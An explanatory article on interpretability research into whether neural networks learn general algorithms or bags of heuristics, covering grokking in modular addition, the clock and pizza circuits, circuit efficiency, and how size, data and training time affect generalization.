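# Do larger and longer-trained neural networks replace heuristics with general algorithms?

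## What would it mean for a network to replace heuristics with an algorithm?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and large networks have billions of them. A training procedure sets the parameters by repeatedly running the network on training examples, comparing its answers with the right ones, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each round is called a training step. Developers then run the network on a held-out test, a set of examples kept out of training, to check that it can do more than repeat stored answers. Language models are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text.

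Training rewards correct answers however the network computes them, so two networks with the same score may work quite differently. Researchers have long asked whether networks shift from stored answers and narrow rules towards procedures that work on every case as they grow and train for longer. The difference matters most on unfamiliar inputs, where a narrow rule can fail without warning.

### Three ways to add 47 and 38

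A network could memorize, which means storing the answer for each pair of numbers in its training examples. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough for even a small network to do this.

It could also combine two rules. If one number is between 45 and 49 and the other is between 35 and 39, the sum is in the eighties. If one number ends in 7 and the other ends in 8, the sum ends in 5. Only 85 fits both rules, although neither rule alone gives the exact sum.

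Or it could use the addition method children learn at school. Seven and eight make 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1. Four, three and the carried 1 make 8. The same steps work for numbers of any length.

All three methods return 85, so this sum cannot tell them apart. Other sums can:

| Sum | Stored table | Combined rules | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 38, a training example | 85 | 85 | 85 |
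| 46 + 37, left out of training | no entry | 83 | 83 |
| 44 + 38, left out of training | no entry | 72 (wrong) | 82 |
| 4,747 + 3,838, longer than any training example | no entry | last digit only | 8,585 |

The error on 44 + 38 comes from a neighbouring size rule. Suppose this rule gives "the seventies" whenever a number from 40 to 44 is added to one from 35 to 39. That is right for 15 of the 25 possible pairs. For the other ten, the combined answer is exactly ten too low.

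Each of these rules is a heuristic, a narrow rule that gives a right or nearly right answer on some inputs and fails on others. A bag of heuristics adds up the separate contributions of many such rules, with no overall procedure. Column addition is a general algorithm because it gives the right answer for every input of the task, including kinds that training never covered. A bag with narrower, overlapping size rules could still get every two-digit sum right, and a test made up only of two-digit sums couldn't distinguish it from column addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several language models do arithmetic with such a bag.

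Researchers disagree about what counts as a heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues use the term when a neuron, an individual unit in a network's layers, responds to a recognisable pattern, such as subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. They define a heuristic as a comparison rule that disagrees with the correct rule for at least one pair. "Pick the larger numeral" is a heuristic because it picks 110 cm, although 1.2 m is longer.

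Both definitions have awkward cases. A neuron that responds whenever two last digits add up to ten or more matches a pattern, so it could pass as a heuristic on the neuron-based definition, yet it also performs the carry in column addition. The task-based definition runs into trouble when rules combine. In the task that Sasaki and colleagues set, the correct answer depends on the sign of

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

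where r₁ and r₂ are the numerals and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of the units. Each bracket alone is a heuristic. Their plain sum is the exact rule. So whether a network has a bag or an algorithm can turn on how finely it registers each cue and how it weights them. For one model with 4 billion parameters, Sasaki and colleagues could check. On near-ties, the exact sum accounted for about 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, while the bare signs of the two brackets accounted for about 76%. That is good evidence for coarse cues, though the authors allow that an exact computation may run alongside them.

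### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The network has learned the algorithm" can mean that a general method exists somewhere in the network, that this method determines the output, that it has displaced the heuristics, or that it serves many tasks. Each claim needs its own evidence.

A network can contain a method that doesn't determine its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but the network's final choice was a different move. The network still computed future moves normally in these cases. When the researchers weakened a preference for safe play in the late layers, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

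A network can use an algorithm for some outputs without having replaced its heuristics. The algorithm may determine the output in hard cases while older heuristics still determine it in easy ones. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) state in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that they do not claim the network looks ahead in every position. Replacement is a change, so showing it requires measuring at least two networks, either an earlier and a later copy of the same one or a smaller and a larger one, and finding that heuristics contribute less in the later or larger network.

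A network could replace all its heuristics and still use an unrelated procedure for each task. Finding that tasks share components doesn't establish that they share a procedure, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows. A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. When they built circuits from large components, switching off another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as switching off its own; by one extraction method, the gap was 0.7 percentage points. When they built circuits from single neurons, only those for closely related tasks overlapped. The same network can therefore appear to have one shared mechanism or many separate ones, depending on the size of the components.

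### Look-ahead, search and unified search

Look-ahead means using a representation of future moves or words to choose the present one. In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White then checkmates with the rook. A network looks ahead here if it represents the rook move and plays the knight move because of it.

Search also requires generating several possible courses of action, evaluating them and choosing among them. Jenner and colleagues tested a single line of play and said they had not tested whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since reported evidence that the same network considers multiple move sequences. That is a step towards search, but a network could represent two lines without scoring them and picking the better one. *Risks from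 Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) sets a stricter standard, which also requires the system to explicitly represent the objective it scores candidates against. Good results are not enough to show that a system searches, because the search may have been done by its designer, as with a bottle cap that holds water in well.

Unified search is a single internal search process that a network uses for many different tasks. The idea follows *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), which describes a process that takes a goal from a broad range and returns a plan for it. Its main property is that it can be retargeted, just as a route planner can be given any start and destination. It can work out a plan one part at a time instead of listing whole plans and comparing them. For example, a person planning a shopping trip first finds a free hour in the calendar,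 then picks a shop near where they will be.

This flexibility makes search hard to detect. *Searching for Search* points out that a network might search over constraints, such as threats that any good chess plan must meet, and that an experiment looking only for candidate moves would miss this. Failing to find search is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't search. Positive findings are limited too, because even thorough search in a chess network is only search for chess moves. Evidence for unified search would have to show the same process working on different kinds of goal.

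All these definitions concern a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. A language model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, and those steps may follow a method that no single forward pass carries out. A reasoning model that Sasaki and colleagues examined often converted the units correctly in writing.

### What the tests can show, and what they miss

A held-out test can rule out pure memorization if the test examples were absent from training. It seldom distinguishes a bag of heuristics from a general algorithm, because its examples are usually of the same kind as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs of a kind that was absent or rare in training, such as longer numbers. Success on such a test is much stronger evidence of a general method. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have the method but something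 else may override it, as in the chess puzzles, or the input format may interfere. For example, many language models take in a number like 226 as one unit, while column addition needs the separate digits.

The remaining methods examine activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes for a given input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. Jenner and colleagues built one that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe's own training does not explain all of its accuracy on the trained network.

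But a probe can read information that the network never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called this a main limitation of the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the information may be left over from earlier processing. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example in a network that counts objects in images. In its final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the activations for the parts of the image that held objects, yet replacing those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the same parts flipped the answer, even though the probe did poorly on them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also reports that many of the features that probes weight heavily have little effect on behaviour.

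Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers replace some of the activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If inserting activations from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, the patched part contains information about the landmark. One could look for column addition in the same way, by taking the activations suspected of representing the carry in 47 + 38 and inserting them into the run for 42 + 31, which has no carry. If the answer changes from 73 to 83, the network has something that acts as a carry, at least for those sums.

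That last qualification always applies, since patching results hold only for the kinds of input that the researchers chose. Copying activations from a working run into a failing one tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the part is necessary. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) argues that patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether a part's effect would survive a change elsewhere. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In one well-studied circuit of the small language model GPT-2, the paper reports that changing an upstream part altered a later part's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

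Ablation is a blunter method, in which researchers switch off a component to see what the network can no longer do. It can understate a component's importance, because other components may take over its role. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described language models in which one layer compensated after another was removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that little of this compensation is a reaction to damage. In four models, they found components that had already been opposing the removed signal, so removing that signal left them nothing to oppose. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching one of several redundant parts can flip a decision even though removing any single one changes nothing.

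Ablation can also overstate a component's importance, because removing almost any large part of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and type. Compensation is a bigger problem for the claim that an algorithm has replaced the heuristics. If the network stays accurate when researchers disable the heuristics, the heuristics may no longer matter, or other components may be compensating for their loss.

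### What "scale" mixes together

Scaling up a network can mean increasing the number of parameters, the number of training steps, or the amount of data, meaning distinct training examples. These can vary separately. For example, a network can take a million steps over the same thousand examples. Experiments on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) similarly train a network for a very long time on a fixed set of examples.

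Training a language model for longer usually also means training it on more data, because most steps use new text. Researchers often study training through checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save along the way. Nikankin and colleagues followed one 6.9-billion-parameter model from step 23,000 to step 143,000. Model size stays fixed in such a study, but any change in the model's method could come from either longer training or more data.

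Comparisons of released models are worse for isolating the effect of size, because the models may differ in other ways. A developer's large model may have been trained on more text than its small one, on a different mixture of text, or with different settings, and the small one may have learned partly from the large one's outputs. Even training both on identical text for the same number of steps does not quite isolate the effect of size, because larger networks tend to reach a given error in fewer steps. A difference at step 100,000 may therefore reflect a stage of learning that the smaller network would reach later. Comparing networks at equal error as well as at equal steps helps to separate these explanations.

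A clean experiment would train many networks from scratch, vary one quantity while holding the other two fixed, and repeat each run from different random starting parameters. Researchers can afford this for small networks, but a single training run of a frontier model is so expensive that they mostly have to work with whatever the developers release.

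## What changes inside a small network when it suddenly generalizes?

The clearest evidence that a network can replace stored answers with a general method comes from small networks that learn modular arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 97, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 96, then start again at 0, so 96 + 2 = 1. The whole task fits in a table, and the networks are small enough for researchers to study their parameters in detail.

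### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on division modulo 97. Dividing x by y here means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network had about 400,000 parameters and received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. The researchers trained it on a random half of all pairs and held out the other half.

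The network answered almost every training pair correctly after fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the held-out pairs until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues used the name "grokking" for this jump to good performance on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples.

We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the network found a general method at the last moment or built one gradually. One clue came from networks that had learned modular addition. When Power and colleagues plotted what these networks had learned about each number, the numbers tended to lie on circles or cylinders.

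### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained the circles. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, then worked out from its parameters and activations how it adds.

The method treats numbers as rotations. On a dial with 113 marks, turning by a marks and then by b marks ends at the mark for a + b, and the wrapping takes care of itself. The network represents a position on the dial by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, adding 1 to a number turns the dial by k marks instead of one. With w = 2πk/113, the computation at each frequency has three steps:

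1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Multiply and combine these to get the coordinates of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

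A dial with seven marks is small enough to work through by hand. Take a = 3 and b = 5, whose sum, 8, wraps round to 1. At frequency 1, the coordinates of 3 are (−0.90, 0.43) and those of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97). Step 2 turns them into (0.62, 0.78), which are the coordinates of 1. Step 3 then gives these scores:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
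| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.62, so modest noise could change which answer scores highest. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at the others.

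The larger network used only five of its 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The same cancellation works there. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as high as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network depends on this method. A weighted sum of the cosines at the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they deleted the other frequencies from the scores, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 70%. When they removed the five frequencies from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than uniform guessing. So the general method exists in the network and determines its output.

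Four more networks, started from different random parameters, learned the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the selection of frequencies as a lottery, in which they compete during training and a favourable start helps some win.

### The circuit forms before test accuracy jumps

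To find out when the method appeared, Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and measured two quantities. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in its scores, which measures how well the general circuit would do on its own. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when only those five frequencies are removed, which measures how well the network could still answer those pairs from memory.

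During memorization, which lasted until about step 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together because the network was fitting its training pairs without using the five frequencies.

During circuit formation, from step 1,400 to step 9,400, training loss and test loss both stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was moving from stored answers to rotation on the pairs it had memorized, without a visible change in accuracy.

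During cleanup, between steps 9,400 and 14,000, test loss suddenly dropped and the parameters shrank sharply. Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's parameters and so removes stored answers once the circuit makes them redundant.

The general circuit was therefore largely in place before test accuracy jumped. Until cleanup, leftover memorization added noise to the scores for unseen pairs and hid the circuit's answers. When the researchers removed that noise by keeping only the five frequencies, the partly trained network became more accurate.

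This is the clearest known case of displacement. The researchers followed one network through training and used excluded loss to measure directly what it could do without the general circuit. Deleting the five frequencies early in training did little harm, so the deletion itself does not break a memorized solution. Late in training, the same deletion made the network fail even on pairs it had once answered from memory, so no working copy of the stored table remained.

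The method is limited in practice because researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes. Nanda and colleagues had to know the final five frequencies before they could see them growing, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

Later work places the origin of the algorithm even earlier. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined simpler networks without attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between positions in the input. Their input weights formed waves, and the offset of the output wave equalled the sum of the offsets for a and b, as addition by rotation requires. This pattern largely held even in networks that never generalized because too many of their training labels were wrong. The researchers took the offsets from networks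 that scored 0.40% and used them to build idealized networks that scored 95.8%. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present.

That conclusion is a little strong, because the researchers supplied the clean wave shapes themselves and took only the offsets from the trained networks. The result shows that the networks contained much of the information needed for the algorithm, but a network that scores 0.40% is not running the algorithm in any useful sense. The result is still good evidence against the idea that the network discovers the method at the moment of the jump.

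Generalization may not be permanent. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer on the same addition task and reports a later phase, "anti-grokking", in which generalization breaks down.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the rotation method the clock and shows that other networks reach perfect accuracy on modular addition by a different procedure, which it calls the pizza. The clock needs to multiply the coordinates of a and b, which attention makes possible. When the researchers fixed attention at a constant value, the network averaged the two points instead.

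A clock face shows why averaging works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 once the hours wrap round. The midpoint between 7 and 9, which also add up to 4, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so to find the sum the network only has to determine which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in.

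The procedure fails for numbers opposite each other on the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Zhong and colleagues worked with addition modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still have midpoints close to the centre. In their formula, the pizza's score at frequency k is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, where p is the number of marks on the dial. This factor is close to zero for nearly opposite pairs. In the seven-mark example above, the right answer would total about 1.75 instead of 3, and the best wrong answer would total about 0.22.

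The researchers also used the formula to tell the two procedures apart. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. A single circle gave only 32.8% accuracy, with errors concentrated on nearly opposite pairs. All six circles together gave 100%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle lie closer together on another.

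Which procedure a network learned depended on its design. As Zhong and colleagues increased attention from constant to fully learned, one-layer networks switched rather sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched only at stronger attention. Among networks that generalized perfectly, size therefore affected which method they learned.

Many networks did not arrange the numbers in circles. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, 34% of one-layer networks had circular representations, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some networks placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The researchers left the analysis of these networks to future work.

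### One procedure or several?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks' methods vary less than they seem to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only 10 belongs to both sets.

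In McCracken and colleagues' account, a neuron responds when the answer falls within a set of numbers that lie close together on the dial at the neuron's frequency. Adding up the neurons' contributions picks out the number the sets have in common. The sets are only approximate when the modulus is prime, as 59 and 113 are, because no smaller number except 1 divides it evenly. McCracken and colleagues found that the account fitted clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, at depths of one to four layers.

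They also proved that, assuming neurons respond in simple waves, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. Their bound implies that with four random frequencies, there is at least a 50% chance that the correct answer out of 113 outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. This agrees well with the three to five frequencies in the networks Nanda and colleagues trained.

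Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They grouped all the neurons that contribute to each representation, compared the shapes these groups form across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that clock and pizza networks implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations.

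Part of this disagreement is about how coarsely to describe a computation. McCracken and colleagues describe a template that networks can implement in different ways, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared could both fit this template, even though only one network's scores depend strongly on the distance between a and b.

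The unified account also makes the supposed algorithm look more like a bag of heuristics. Each neuron responds to a recognisable set of answers, so Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a heuristic. A single pizza circle is a heuristic on almost any definition, since it is right for some pairs and predictably wrong for others. The network adds up these contributions to reach its answer. Unlike the heuristics in an ordinary bag, they all follow the same formula at different frequencies and offsets, and that formula explains why their sum is right for every pair.

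### The dispute over group operations

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group. Another is the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where doing two rearrangements in a row is always equivalent to doing a single one. Small networks also grok the task of combining these rearrangements, but researchers who examined the same kind of network disagreed about what it had learned.

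*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network extends the rotation method by representing each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers that can describe rotations in several dimensions. In this account, the network multiplies the two matrices and gives the highest score to the answer that, when undone after the two rearrangements, returns everything to its starting place.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) argued that the network uses a procedure based on sets of rearrangements. For example, a neuron might distinguish the rearrangements that move object 2 to place 4 from all the others. The neuron stays near zero if the combined rearrangement belongs to that set, and otherwise raises the scores of answers outside it. Together, many such neurons give one answer the highest score.

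In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons fit both descriptions but that both are incomplete. The matrix account does not explain how the network carries out the multiplication, and the set-based account leaves many of the weights unexplained. Wu and colleagues proposed a combined account and tested it unusually strictly. They wrote a program that uses the account to prove a minimum accuracy for a network in less time than running every input would take.

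Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the rearrangements of five objects and found that all of them were accurate when run on every input. Using the combined account, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks but could prove nothing for roughly half. Using the set-based account, they could prove nothing for any network, though they allow that their translation of it may have been too pessimistic. They claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined.

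They also took the interventions that had supported the set-based account and repeated them on a network for which that account could not be true. The results pointed in the same direction, so ablation and similar interventions can have the predicted effect even when the explanation behind the prediction is wrong. The evidence for modular addition is stronger because Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with their own formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

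The dispute is over how the group networks generalized, not whether they did. It has been hard to settle even for networks with one hidden layer and a task whose mathematics is fully known.

### Why this task produces such a clean switch

Modular addition has one exact rule that covers every pair of numbers. Once a network has a circuit for that rule, weight decay can remove the stored answers without reducing accuracy. In a task with exceptions, such as forming English plurals, some stored answers would still be useful alongside the rule.

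But an exact rule doesn't guarantee that a network will generalize. Power and colleagues also tried the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which is as exact as addition. Their networks memorized the training examples but never generalized within the allotted training time, even with 95% of the table as training data.

The table is also small. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had fewer than 4,000 training pairs, so it could quickly memorize them, and the general circuit later displaced this memorized solution. The table's size lets researchers check every possible input. But "general" here means only that the network can complete this one table. It has no symbol for any number above 112, so researchers can't test it on larger numbers.

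In grokking experiments, the network trains on the same pairs thousands of times. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, or 1,882 pairs, because networks with a larger share generalize without the delay. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. But a late rise in accuracy on images doesn't show that an exact procedure has replaced stored answers, since image recognition has no simple exact rule for researchers to look for.

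Nanda and colleagues tested the role of repetition by training a network on ordinary five-digit addition. When they drew new pairs of numbers at every step, training loss and test loss fell together. The network learned the digits of the answer in separate bursts, but it did not grok, because pairs almost never repeated and it had no memorized answers to discard. When they limited the training data to 700 examples, the gap between training and test loss returned, and so did grokking. Language models mostly train on new text, so they are closer to the experiment with new pairs.

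## What decides whether the general solution wins: data, size or training time?

Once a network answers every training pair correctly, a better method can't raise its training accuracy. Some networks still later replace their stored answers with a general circuit, while others don't, however long they train. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this difference, which differ on the roles of data, size and training time.

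### Why stored answers become expensive

The theory with the most direct tests comes from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A network gives every possible answer a score. The loss keeps falling as the right answer's score pulls further ahead of the others, even when the network already gets every training pair right. Larger parameters produce larger scores, so this part of the loss pushes the parameters up. Weight decay pushes them down. Training therefore minimizes a sum:

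total loss = error on the training examples + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the norm of the parameters, a measure of their overall size, and α sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores for right answers with a small norm. When a network contains both a memorizing circuit and a general one, training can reduce the total by strengthening the more efficient circuit and shrinking the other.

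The amount of data matters because a memorizing circuit has to store another answer for every new training pair, so it needs a larger norm to keep its scores as high. A general circuit already gives the right answer for the new pair and needs no change. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a general circuit needs a norm of 30, while a memorizing circuit needs 20 for 1,000 examples, 30 for 2,000 and 40 for 3,000. Training can then reduce the penalty on the norm by moving to the general circuit at 3,000 examples, or to the memorizing circuit at 1,000. The critical data size is the point where both circuits need the same norm, here 2,000 examples.

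Generalization comes late only if the general circuit is slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one right on every input and the other right only on the training examples. Training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed. Test loss fell late when the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. It fell at once when both tables strengthened equally fast, and never fell when the general table was less efficient.

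### Making a network forget the general method

Varma and colleagues then tested the theory on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They produced networks that only memorized by replacing the right answers with random ones. They produced networks that only generalized by using large training sets, and checked that the rotation method accounted for over 95% of the size of the scores. As the theory predicts, the norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones. However, results varied a lot between random starts, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

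The theory also predicts that a network will lose its general method if its training set shrinks below the critical size. The researchers took networks that had learned from the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. Below a fairly sharp threshold, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed at 100%. They called this "ungrokking". Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks trained only on examples they had already seen. Changing the strength of weight decay barely moved the threshold, which also fits the theory, since stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more.

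Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six finished with partial generalization. One reached 83% test accuracy. Another, with 1,532 examples, stayed near 55% for ten million passes through its training data before it reached 100%. These results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows mixtures but doesn't require them.

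The data threshold also depends on where training starts. Networks that started from random parameters reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalized kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't decide the outcome, because if it did, the starting point wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

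### Larger networks get better at both methods

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, studied this competition in networks of different sizes. They also trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, and they varied the width, the number of values the network uses to represent each position in its input. The critical data size fell as networks grew. A network of width 64 generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. But larger networks also memorized more of the table when the researchers assigned random answers to all of it.

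These two trends can pull in opposite directions, and which one dominates depends on the amount of data. The researchers trained networks with widths from 4 to 100 and found:

| Training examples | Test accuracy as width increased |
|---|---|
| 2,600 | Rose, fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, then partly recovered |
| 3,000 | Rose, dipped between widths 28 and 36, then became nearly perfect |
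| 4,000 or 5,000 | Rose throughout |

The narrowest networks can't store every training pair, so they can reduce their training error further only by learning something general. Somewhat wider networks can store all the pairs, and with little data, storing them is more efficient than learning a general solution. Enlarging a network can therefore stop it from generalizing if the training set is small enough. In still wider networks, the general solution becomes more efficient again.

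Huang and colleagues inferred all this from test accuracy and didn't measure how efficient the circuits were at different widths. Some of their thresholds may reflect how long they trained the networks. Varma and colleagues saw a network of width 128 generalize from 1,532 examples, but only after about 18 million passes.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random answers, which the network could only memorize. Test accuracy on addition stayed negligible until the network was about 1,570 times larger than one that learned addition alone. The researchers suggest that a network needs spare capacity for the general circuit after storing the random answers, and they compare this to language models, which have to store many facts while learning general skills. However, doubling the number of random answers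 hardly changed the required size, which fits that explanation poorly. The researchers also increased depth and width together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

### Why small networks may generalize without a delay

A network that can memorize its training data won't necessarily do so before it generalizes. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of different sizes. For each size, they measured how long the network took to generalize on modular division from half of the table, and how long it took to memorize an equal amount of data with random answers.

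Small networks generalized faster than they memorized, and did so without a delay even when they had more than enough capacity to store their training set. As size increased, memorization time fell more steeply than generalization time, until networks memorized first and generalized later. The size at which the two times crossed correlated strongly with the size at which the delay began (rank correlation 0.988 across ten moduli), although it was typically about 48% too large.

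The delay also faded as the table grew. A larger modulus means more pairs to memorize, and for moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no network size produced a delay in all ten runs. Grokking is therefore a poor sign of whether a network will learn a general method, because both the smallest networks that learn the task and networks with plenty of data can generalize without it.

Larger networks generalized sooner than smaller ones, though they took longer to generalize relative to the time they took to memorize. In Song and Ye's fit, the time to generalize was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −1.11, so doubling the parameters cut that time by slightly more than half.

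### Measuring data against width

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a much smaller effect of size. The experiment covered 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers and no attention, using addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. It combined three widths, four shares of the table as training data, four strengths of weight decay and four learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. For those runs, the best-fitting formula was

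T ∝ H^−0.27 × D^−2.04 × η^−0.50 × λ^−0.64

where T is the number of steps to reach 95%, H the width, D the share of the table, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay.

Doubling the data divides the time by 2^2.04, or about 4.1, while doubling the width divides it by 2^0.27, or about 1.2. To match a doubling of data, the width would have to grow by a factor of 2^(2.04/0.27), or about 190.

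The figure of 190 illustrates the shape of the fitted curve and shouldn't be used as a forecast. Kataria's widths ran only from 128 to 512, a factor of four. The width exponent also has a standard error of 0.10, and moving it by that much in either direction changes the figure to about 46 or 4,100. The data exponent is steadier, staying between −1.88 and −2.15 when Kataria changed the accuracy threshold for generalizing.

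The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, or 82% when interactions between the settings are added. Those interactions show that the effect of width depends on the learning rate and weight decay, so −0.27 is best read as an average over the settings Kataria chose. The formula leaves out the 59 finished runs that never reached 95%, although a second analysis that included them found effects in the same directions. Most configurations had only one random start.

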